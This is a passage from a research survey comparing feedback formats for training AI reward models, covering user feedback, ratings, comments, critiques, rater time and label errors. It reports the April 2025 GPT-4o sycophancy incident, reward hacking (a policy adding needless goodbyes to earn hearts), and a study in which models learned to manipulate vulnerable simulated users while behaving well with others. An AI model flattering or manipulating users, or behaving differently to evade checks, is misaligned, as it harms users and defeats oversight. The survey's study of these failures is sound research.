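Shi and colleagues improved three small models with their pairs, but most of the improvement didn't depend on user feedback. On Arena-Hard, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. A comparison version trained on responses that GPT-4 had both written and judged, with no user feedback, reached 30.5%. Models trained on the user-based data usually scored slightly higher on other measures too, though with Qwen 2 the GPT-4-written version was slightly behind on only two of four.

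Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of a complaint helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, either from the original prompt alone or from the prompt and the complaint, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on part of WildBench, which has longer questions from real users. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

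| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New responses to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

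Using the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long ones, where imitating GPT-4o-mini on random prompts worked best. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench prompts, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows the prompts less closely. Personal complaints would have that effect, since a model trained on the pasta example learns to offer vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

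Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges instead. They had two models revise responses that real users had criticised. The larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the criticism and 89% with it, while the smaller model improved from 26% to 53%. But when only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

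These figures are rough because human checks agreed poorly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem was fixed (kappa 0.24). The evidence is stronger for errors the researchers planted, where agreement was 0.81. Even for these errors, the judge chose the larger model's correct revision only 55% of the time. So AI judges, which Liu's tests relied on, undervalue some corrections. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual responses and didn't train policies on the feedback, so the losses on WildBench may still be real.

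The most recent training results are modestly positive. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that Shi's team had selected for feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations it reached 50.7%, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains on reasoning and other tasks from users' own messages.

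Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On the first RewardBench it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. The models had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. Training a policy with the model's scores raised the policy's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an established reward model was used.

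Correcting a few labels had a large effect on safety because the original labels were consistently wrong in the same direction. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. In their 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that call for a refusal, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts.

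### When star ratings failed and searches worked

Deliberate ratings can be less useful than behaviour. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examines Spanish translations of product titles on eBay. Shoppers had given 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 titles, half of which had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations, their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05).

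The experts hardly agreed with each other either (kappa 0.12), perhaps because many titles are just strings of keywords. Shoppers may also have been rating the product or its picture. Training directly on the star ratings barely changed the BLEU score, from 28.4 to 28.2, and training on random ratings gave the same result.

The search data came from shoppers who typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title. One shopper searched for "candado" (a lock), but the title used another Spanish word, "cerradura". Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded translations that used the shopper's own words.

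| Training | BLEU | Search words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.4 | 46% |
| eBay's existing translations, without feedback | 34.4 | 63% |
| The same translations, with the search reward | 34.5 | 68% |

Nearly all the improvement in BLEU came from training on product titles. The search reward mainly increased the use of shoppers' words, as it was designed to do, and this matters to a shop. The reward may have worked because shoppers typed their queries before they saw any title and had a practical reason to choose the right words, rather than giving an opinion about the translation.

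### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, such as better use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. It didn't report an experiment that isolated the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

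The tests before launch had the same weakness as the training signal. If people enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them will do well both in training on their approval and in a test that measures it. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

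Meta gave a more detailed account of a similar experiment soon afterwards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which responses users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses received one, and all the others counted as negative examples. The researchers then trained policies with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

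| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The policies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, the policy sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even repeatedly in one conversation. People often give a heart at the end of a chat, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with approval. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate responses from inaccurate ones. Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which fits the lower weight better than the higher one.

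More harmful strategies can also earn approval. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to manipulate them and behaved properly with the rest. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss this.

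### Volume, real tasks and privacy

The strongest argument for these signals is their volume. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each person saw ten responses a week and users reacted to 0.1% of all responses, that would give five million labels a week. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports more than 170,000 samples of feedback from public chats alone.

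These labels also come from people with real tasks, who may know things a rater can't, such as whether the code ran on their own computer. Variety among users seems to help too. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models.

Privacy is harder to protect with ordinary users than with paid raters, who know that a developer will use their judgements for training. Someone who rephrases a question about their health may not think of the rephrasing as feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on conversations could leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent. WildChat obtained consent by offering people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs, but people who accept that offer may not be typical users.

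## Which labels show why a response was preferred?

Ratings of separate qualities show where a response was weak, and written comments can identify the exact fault. Training reward models to predict several qualities or to imitate comments has slightly lowered their accuracy. Comments have been more useful for revising responses and for checking the reasons a reward model generates.

### Reasons in the data and reasons in the reward model

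Developers who ask for interpretable labels may want to read the rater's reason in the data, or they may want the trained reward model to show a reason for its score. A comparison provides neither. Collecting reasons doesn't guarantee that the reward model will show any, because a developer can ask raters for careful comments and then train only on their choices.

In an example from *Bridging the Gap*, a model summarises a text about the promise and ethical problems of artificial intelligence as "AI can change industries." A rater could score the summary 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, or write "Misses the ethical concerns." The relevance score shows that the content falls short, but only the comment identifies what is missing.

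The table applies this to answer B, which wrongly gives oxygen's share of the atmosphere as 78%.

| Label | Possible record | Reason visible in the data | What the reward model can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A chosen, B rejected | None | One score |
| Attribute ratings | Correctness 2, coherence 4 | The weak quality | A score for each quality |
| Comment | "78% is nitrogen's share, not oxygen's" | The error | A written critique, if the developer trains it to write one |
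| Rubric | "All figures are right": no | The unmet requirement | A verdict on each requirement |

### Scores for several qualities

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 raters scored every response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A higher score is not always better for the last two, since a long answer may contain useful detail or padding. The reward model has five outputs $r_k$, one for each attribute, and learns each one by the same regression as a single rating. The developer then combines the outputs with weights $w_k$:

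$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The table shows invented weights and scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the two answers about atmospheric gases.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | |
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The developer can see that 1.2 points of A's two-point lead come from helpfulness, 0.6 from correctness and 0.2 from brevity. Helpfulness contributes the most but explains the least, because it is close to an overall verdict. The scores also don't show which statement in B is wrong. Span labels with error types, as in Wu's experiments, do show this.

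In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference tests, a reward model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of a model trained on helpfulness alone. A difference that small could be due to chance. But the true gap may be larger than 0.6 points, because the researchers gave the five-attribute model an advantage by tuning its weights on RewardBench itself. They tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a grid of about four million combinations. The five-attribute model did better on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, scoring 85.5 against 84.2.

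Even a single helpfulness score is easier to interpret than a score learned from comparisons, which has no fixed scale. The regression model's outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can set a cut-off to remove poor responses from a dataset. The best comparison-trained model in the same study gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

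### What raters write when they explain a choice

The HelpSteer2 raters' justifications averaged about four sentences. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what the justifications discussed. By its classification, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% discussed style, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% discussed whether the response matched the user's views or way of writing.

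The researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. It may also show that the raters knew which reasons were acceptable. Under the guidelines, they were to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, so a rater who liked a response for its friendly tone had good reason to write about something else.

### Training a reward model to imitate the comments

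Wang and colleagues then tested whether training on the justifications would produce a better reward model. They trained one version to take both responses as input and write a rater's explanation, followed by a sentence naming the better response. They trained other versions to write only that sentence, or only "Response 1" or "Response 2".

| What the model learned to write | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
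|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict sentence | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| The chosen response only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. The results by category are more mixed. Explanations helped on difficult chat questions, which most resemble the training data, but reduced performance most on mathematics and programming. A model that has learned to write brief remarks about general chat, as a rater would, may write similar remarks about a proof instead of checking it.

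Training on up to three justifications per pair instead of one also raised the difficult-chat score from 71.7 to 82.2. The dataset had only about 6,600 pairs, and raters wrote their justifications in whatever form they liked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger or more structured collection could give a different result.

All three versions did worse than the best reward models that score each response separately. The researchers suspect that comparing two responses in one step is harder, which would mean the comments aren't the only cause of the low scores.

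### Using comments to revise responses

A comment can also show a model what to fix. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, asked raters to describe the most important shortcoming of a model's summary of a Reddit post. An early OpenAI model wrote five revisions based on the comment and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

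| Version | Preferred to the original summary | Fixed the most important shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with the comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The comments clearly helped the model fix what raters had criticised. Their effect on overall preference is less certain, because the 4.5-point difference between the first two rows is only about one and a half standard errors. The model could improve its summaries considerably without any comment. Similarly, the larger model in Don-Yehiya's tests fixed most problems without seeing the user's criticism.

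After fine-tuning on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 samples. This did better than any of the fine-tuned models, but it needs far more computation for each answer. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions raised the win rate against human summaries to 50.8%, so comments and comparisons seem to provide somewhat different information.

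This method requires a model that can follow comments. In a test that asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Current models are much more capable, so this requirement is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

### How much does a comment add to a choice?

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an analysis of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, where raters gave a choice, a preference strength and comments. The analysis measures how much each label helps a simple classifier predict the majority's choice $Y$. The information in a label $X$ is estimated as

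$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - \text{CE}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the majority's choice before seeing the label, and CE is the classifier's average error after seeing it, both in bits. If majorities favor each side equally often, $H$ is 1 bit. If a rater sides with the majority 90% of the time, knowing that rater's choice leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the choice contributes 0.53.

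In HelpSteer3, the choice provided most of the information about which response the majority preferred, while strength and comments added little. This is close to guaranteed, because each rater's choice is one of the votes that determine the majority. The result supports using plain choices to learn which response most raters prefer, but it provides little evidence on whether comments would help a developer correct a particular fault, a distinction the survey also makes.

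Comments were much better at predicting preference strength. When the classifier was given the rater's preferred response, the comment added 0.89 bits of information about the strength, out of at most 1.58 for three levels. Shuffling the comments among raters reduced this to about zero. But the comments may have predicted the strength simply by stating it. HelpSteer3's guidelines build on those for HelpSteer2, where the sample justifications begin with sentences such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", and the survey doesn't mention removing such sentences.

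The survey also says language feedback explains disagreement between raters, but its experiment predicted disagreement from the two responses rather than the comments, because comments written to justify a choice would partly reveal that choice. The responses explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement overall, but only 0.6% in general chat and 1.5% in programming. Raters disagreed most on the multilingual prompts, so the overall figure may be higher largely because the classifier recognised those prompts.

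### Turning comments into a rubric

A rubric lists requirements that a judge can check one at a time. For the gases question, it might require the answer to name the right three gases, give only correct figures and use no more than two sentences. Answer B meets all but the second requirement, so it scores two out of three if they have equal weight. The developer can see from the individual checks that B lost a point for giving an incorrect figure.

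*RLBFF* (2025) describes how to build such requirements from comments raters have already written. A language model converts each HelpSteer3 comment into principles that a response either fulfils or doesn't, and marks the part of the comment that supports each label. The researchers train reward models on these yes-or-no labels and test them on PrincipleBench, a human-labelled benchmark of how well reward models apply a specified principle. Naming the principle should make it harder for a policy to earn reward through an unrelated feature, such as length.

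Principles taken from comments cover only what raters chose to mention. A developer also has to decide how much weight to give each principle, as with attribute scores. A vague requirement such as "the answer is clear" produces a tidier label than a clarity rating but leaves as much room for interpretation.

### Reward models that write critiques

Most recent critique-writing reward models write their own analysis of the responses instead of imitating human comments. They then give a verdict, and during training they receive a reward if it matches the human label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models. The best critique-writing model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, against 82.4% for the best ordinary one. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify correct answers to hard questions, the best scores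 were 75.1% and 73.7%, respectively.

The two kinds of reward model were built from different starting models, so this result may not reverse the HelpSteer2 finding. The critique-writing method failed when the researchers started from the Llama model they had used for the ordinary reward models. It worked only when they started from a model already trained to reason, and that training may account for the advantage. Writing a critique also took more than 100 times as much computation per judgement, which the researchers consider impractical for most RLHF.

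Training only on the verdict leaves the critique unchecked. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reward models give the same reasons as people. GPT-5 split HelpSteer3 raters' explanations into separate points, and 19 language models each chose the better response and listed their five main reasons. Another model then counted how many of the human points each list contained.

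In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Raters chose response B, partly because A broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 chose B and gave three of the raters' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but gave none of the four. It praised B's emoji and heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length of either response.

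The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the raters' points. Their other reasons may still be valid, because a valid reason earns no credit if no rater wrote it down. Interpreting the figure properly would require knowing how often two people give the same reasons.

Training on verdicts alone lowered the match between the model's critiques and the raters' reasons from 25% to 21%. The critiques increasingly praised one response without comparing it with the other. The researchers then also rewarded the model for matching the raters' reasons, but gave no reward if the verdict was wrong. The match rose to 37%, and JudgeBench accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the match rose only from 24% to 25%, though verdict-only training had cut it to 17%.

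The better reasons also seem to have improved the policy. In an automatic evaluation, a policy trained with the new reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only model. The difference was smaller on difficult general prompts (21.2% compared with 19.1%), and the margins of error overlapped. Human comments were therefore more useful here for checking critiques than they had been as text to imitate.

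*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a more dramatic difference between policies. It compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%. When the models were right, their reasons failed to match a reference explanation 59.0% of the time for the first model and 40.0% for the second. A policy trained with the first model collapsed on tests of general ability, while one trained with the second kept improving. A comparison of two reward models can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, especially since the models also differed in size and training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations and graded the matches, and its own mismatch rate was by far the lowest, at 5.6%.

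### Checking whether a reason supports the verdict

A critique can differ from a rater's explanation and still be right. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each critique without a reference explanation, based on its soundness (its claims are true and follow from one another), coverage (it addresses the important differences) and decision support (its claims are enough to justify the verdict). The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores, so a critique that scores zero on any one of them also scores zero overall.

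Decision support is calculated by assuming the worst about any criterion the critique leaves out. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6, completeness 0.3 and style 0.1, and a critique gives better writing as its only reason for preferring answer A. Answer B could still be better on accuracy and completeness, so A's lead could be as low as 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.8, which is a support score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the critique instead points out a false figure in B, it establishes A's advantage on accuracy, so A's lead is at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the support score is 0.6.

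Sun and colleagues used these scores to build training pairs, including about 3,000 in which both critiques reached the right verdict but one argued for it better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on data built from the same source using verdicts alone. Language models did the checking, so a critique could still score well if it contained an error they missed.

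### Is the stated reason the real one?

A model can choose a response for one reason and write down another, so even a sound critique may not give the real reason for the verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons and ignored its verdicts, it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

A more direct test is to change one feature of a response and see whether the verdict changes. RM-Bench does this with length. One of the ordinary reward models in the HelpSteer3-Preference study scored the correct response higher 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. HelpSteer3-Preference based its instructions on the HelpSteer2 guidelines, which told raters to penalise unnecessary length. A developer who read only the guidelines and comments would probably not have predicted this bias towards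 longer responses.

Swapping the order of the responses is a similar test, since a good reason should hold in either order. Sun and colleagues' training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by up to 14.8 points over the untrained models, although it did not directly reward consistency.

Human explanations may be incomplete in the same way. HelpSteer2 raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues think the second response may have made a stronger impression because raters read it last. Raters would be unlikely to notice this effect or write it down. Stronger models may also have supplied the second response more often, in which case the raters were right to prefer it.

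## How much rater time does each format take?

Marking faults adds little to a rater's time when the responses are long, because reading and judging them already take most of it. With short responses, writing an explanation or correction can take several times as long as giving a simpler label.

Two of the timings below come from studies with other aims. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected professional raters' choices and reasons to test whether a language model could imitate each rater. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared judgements of written and spoken responses, and the table gives the time for written responses.

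| Study | What raters read | Raters | Choosing or scoring | Marking, explaining or writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Answers to factual questions, with Wikipedia passages | 15 screened crowdworkers | Six comparisons among four answers: 6 min | Marks and a correction for one answer: 6 min. Writing an answer (other workers): 15 min |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long responses about a document | 4 raters | Choice: 419 s | Choice plus marks: 455 s |
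| Scheurer and colleagues | Reddit posts and summaries of about 29 tokens | 31 screened raters | Choice: 62 s | Comment: 183 s. New summary: 196 s |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | One translated sentence | 10 students | – | Marks: about 10 s. Correction: about 50 s |
| He and colleagues | A chat of 3 to 5 turns and two responses | 32 in-house professionals | Choice: 56 to 57 s | Spoken reasons: 275 to 309 s more |
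| Broukhim and colleagues | A chat and two responses | 48 online workers | Two scores and a choice: 79 s | – |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Two chatbot responses | 5 raters | Stated payment: 6% to 10% longer than a choice | – |

Kreutzer and colleagues reported that correcting took about five times as long as marking, a difference of 42 seconds. The table's times for marking and correcting are calculated from those two figures. The time for stated payments is the raters' own estimate.

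Times are easier to compare within a row than between rows, partly because the researchers cleaned the timing data differently. For example, Scheurer and colleagues kept only times between 20 seconds and 7 minutes, while He and colleagues removed pauses longer than 30 seconds.

### Why marks can be cheap on long responses

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters took only 36 seconds longer, or 9%, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. They already had to understand a deliberately difficult question, read two long responses and decide which was better. They highlighted more than 400 words in each response, on average, and reading two responses of that length takes about three and a half minutes at 240 words a minute.

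The extra time is surprisingly short given that, for each pair, raters highlighted about 10 passages and ticked about 40 boxes to give their reasons, more than one action per extra second. Marking must have saved time elsewhere, probably because raters who had already marked the faults could choose between the responses more quickly. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that raters have to work out such reasons anyway to make a choice.

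Raters take much longer to give reasons after making a choice than while making it. The professionals in the *PERSONAJUDGE* study made a choice, then watched a replay of their own session and explained their thinking aloud. The replay and explanation took about five times as long as the choice. *PERSONAJUDGE* separated the two stages so that explaining a judgement would not influence it. A developer who mainly wants to save time, however, should collect reasons during the first reading.

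Wu and colleagues reported that a worker took six minutes either to mark and correct one answer or to compare four, so marking and correcting took about four times as long per answer. Four answers make six pairs, so the times show that marking one answer takes no longer than making six comparisons. A developer who planned to collect only one comparison per question would probably find that marking takes longer.

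Marking also looks expensive next to a single score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) estimates that marking and classifying every error in a translated segment can cost up to ten times as much as scoring it. Trained experts can cost twice as much as the bilingual speakers who give scores, so the extra time would account for a factor of about five. The tenfold estimate is rough and based on experience, but it makes sense for short segments, which raters can score almost as soon as they have read them.

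### Why writing is slow

Raters took about three minutes to comment on a summary, three times as long as a comparison took and only 7% less time than writing a new summary. Little of that time was typing, since the comments averaged about 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, which most people can type in under half a minute. Raters must have spent most of it checking the summary against the post and deciding which fault was most important.

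Correcting a translated sentence took 42 more seconds and 42 more clicks and keystrokes than marking it. A practised typist would need much less time for that many keystrokes, so raters probably spent much of that time finding the right words. Longer sentences took about six times as long as shorter ones.

Raters don't always prefer the quicker task. Kreutzer and colleagues paid each of ten students a fixed €100, so faster work meant higher hourly pay. Six still said they generally preferred correcting, the slower task, although they chose marking more often when they could decide sentence by sentence.

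Writing whole answers takes the most rater time of any format in the table. The question-answering experiment had 3,853 training questions, and writing answers to all of them at 15 minutes each would take about 963 hours. Wu and colleagues used written answers for 1,000 questions and marks for the other 2,853, which took about 535 hours. The resulting policy was at least competitive with one trained on written answers to all the questions. Human judges found its answers more complete in 22% of cases and less complete in 17%, with the rest tied.

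### Is comparing faster than scoring?

The evidence on whether comparing is faster than scoring is mixed, and much of it comes from images. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions, and comparing was not significantly faster than rating. Each rating took about 10 seconds, and people spent much of that time reading the caption.

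The specialists in Chinese painting took a median of 12 to 46 seconds to rate a painting, depending on the person, and 21 to 28 seconds to compare a pair. In total, the comparisons took about 15 times as long as the ratings because each specialist made roughly a thousand of them. The time needed to compare every possible pair grows quickly with the number of items. At 25 seconds per judgement, rating 50 items takes 21 minutes, while comparing all 1,225 pairs takes eight and a half hours.

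RLHF usually avoids this problem because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. With two responses per prompt, one comparison replaces two ratings, but the rater reads the same text either way, so comparing probably saves little time when responses are long.

### How many preference pairs does an hour produce?

Marks look far more productive if a developer counts the preference pairs they generate. Each item that CH-Wang and colleagues gave to raters contained two responses. A simple choice between them gives one pair. With marks, each response also gives an average of 4.7 pairs, one for every disliked passage that the model rewrites, so the total is 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4. The number of pairs per rater-hour is then

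$$\text{choice only: } \frac{3600}{419} \times 1 \approx 8.6 \qquad \text{choice and marks: } \frac{3600}{455} \times 10.4 \approx 82$$

By this count, marking is more than nine times as productive, but the extra pairs overlap heavily. If a response has three faults and the model fixes them one at a time, this gives three pairs that share most of their text. All three also depend on one rater's reading of one prompt, so they may all be wrong if that rater misunderstood the question.

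One pair, made of the original and the final version, covers the same three corrections. With only one such pair counted per response, plus the choice, each item yields three pairs. That makes about 24 pairs per hour, less than three times as many as choices alone. The training results support the lower count, because the intermediate versions added little to the policy's quality.

CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, because some kinds may be more useful than others. They then attribute only the small gain from the intermediate versions to the extra 9% of rater time. But the full rewrites also depended on the marks, so it is fairer to compare them with the policy trained on choices alone, which scored much lower even with the same number of pairs. Counting pairs therefore overstates how much new information the marks provide and misses the better quality of each pair.

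### Preparation and expert pay

Rich formats need more preparation, which labelling times don't include. Before the main study, CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark and comment on 100 responses, then sorted the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Wu and colleagues reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification task to select their 15 workers. They also note that each new task may need its own fault categories, which take considerable effort to define.

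Simpler formats also need some training. The professionals in the *PERSONAJUDGE* study attended an introductory session or watched a video and practised on 10 items. Setup time is mostly fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the dataset grows. A small project may spend more time designing fault categories than collecting labels.

Developers can reduce marking time by dropping the error categories. In the method proposed by Kocmi and colleagues, raters mark each error as major or minor and then give an overall score. This was faster than assigning every error to a category, ranked translation systems about as well, and did not require specially trained experts.

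Having an AI system mark errors first saves raters only a little time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators checked and extended such marks, which took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. The translators still had to search the text themselves, because human raters working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. Those systems used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so current models might save more time.

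The AI marks improved the quality of the translators' work, but some translators trusted the marks too much. When Riley and colleagues planted false marks, translators left 13% of them unchanged in the Chinese-English texts and 25% in the English-German ones, and one translator left 79% unchanged.

### The price of several opinions

A developer who wants reliable labels may need to pay for each one several times. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when differences between scores reflect the responses rather than the raters. For written responses, one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.24. A standard formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters from the reliability $r$ of one:

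$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The predicted reliability is 0.56 with four raters and 0.74 with nine. The figure for nine matches what Broukhim and colleagues found with about that many raters. They paid $12 an hour, so a 79-second judgement cost about 26 cents and nine judgements of the same pair cost about $2.37, before any fees to the recruitment website. Using nine raters instead of three triples the cost but raises the predicted reliability only from 0.49 to 0.74.

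Repeated labels can therefore take far more rater time than a richer format. Adding marks raised the time per item by 9% in the long-response study, whereas a second rater doubles it. Marks record what one rater objected to, but finding out whether other people agree requires more raters.

### Computing costs and AI labels

Dense rewards require more computation, but in the question-answering experiment, using three reward models instead of one lengthened training by only about 1%. Wu and colleagues paid workers an average of $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour, so marking the 3,353 training and development questions cost about $5,500. One reinforcement learning run took 15 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $60 assuming $2 per processor-hour.

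The policy was small, and finding good settings took many runs, so computing can be a much larger share of the cost in other projects. Giving more rewards also takes more computing. In the toxicity experiment, the classifier had to score the text after every sentence instead of once at the end.

AI labels are usually much cheaper than human ones. If a language model cost $5 per million tokens, having it read a 2,000-token comparison would cost one cent, compared with 26 cents for one of the online workers. A model that writes a long critique before its verdict would cost more. CH-Wang and colleagues called the cost of their model's rewriting negligible compared with the cost of the raters.

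Cheaper labels, such as AI scores, may not measure the same thing as human ratings. Broukhim and colleagues found that scores from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, differed from the human average by 14 points out of 100 for written responses. They also found that AI scores could help predict where human raters would disagree, so a developer could use them to decide which pairs need several human opinions instead of paying nine people to judge every pair.

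## How well does each format withstand wrong labels?

Comparisons usually preserve the order of two responses even when many labels are wrong, but they lose much of the information about how far apart the responses are in quality. Ratings keep more of that information but are more affected by differences between strict and lenient raters. When raters mark or edit parts of a response, a misplaced mark or faulty edit affects only part of the training signal from that response, though it can teach the model a specific mistake.

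The harm also depends on why the label is wrong, or seems to be.

| Cause | Example | If the same rater judges again | If more raters judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A rater clicks the wrong button | The label usually changes | The slips average out |
| Shared bias | Raters favor longer responses, or whichever they read last | The label stays the same | The bias remains |
| Taste | Some raters want detail and others want brevity | The label stays the same | The raters remain divided |

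Suppose each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time. A majority of five raters will then be right 94% of the time. But if the worse response is longer and raters prefer longer responses, each might pick the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of five would then be right just 32% of the time, so adding raters would make the label less accurate.

### What errors do to comparisons and ratings

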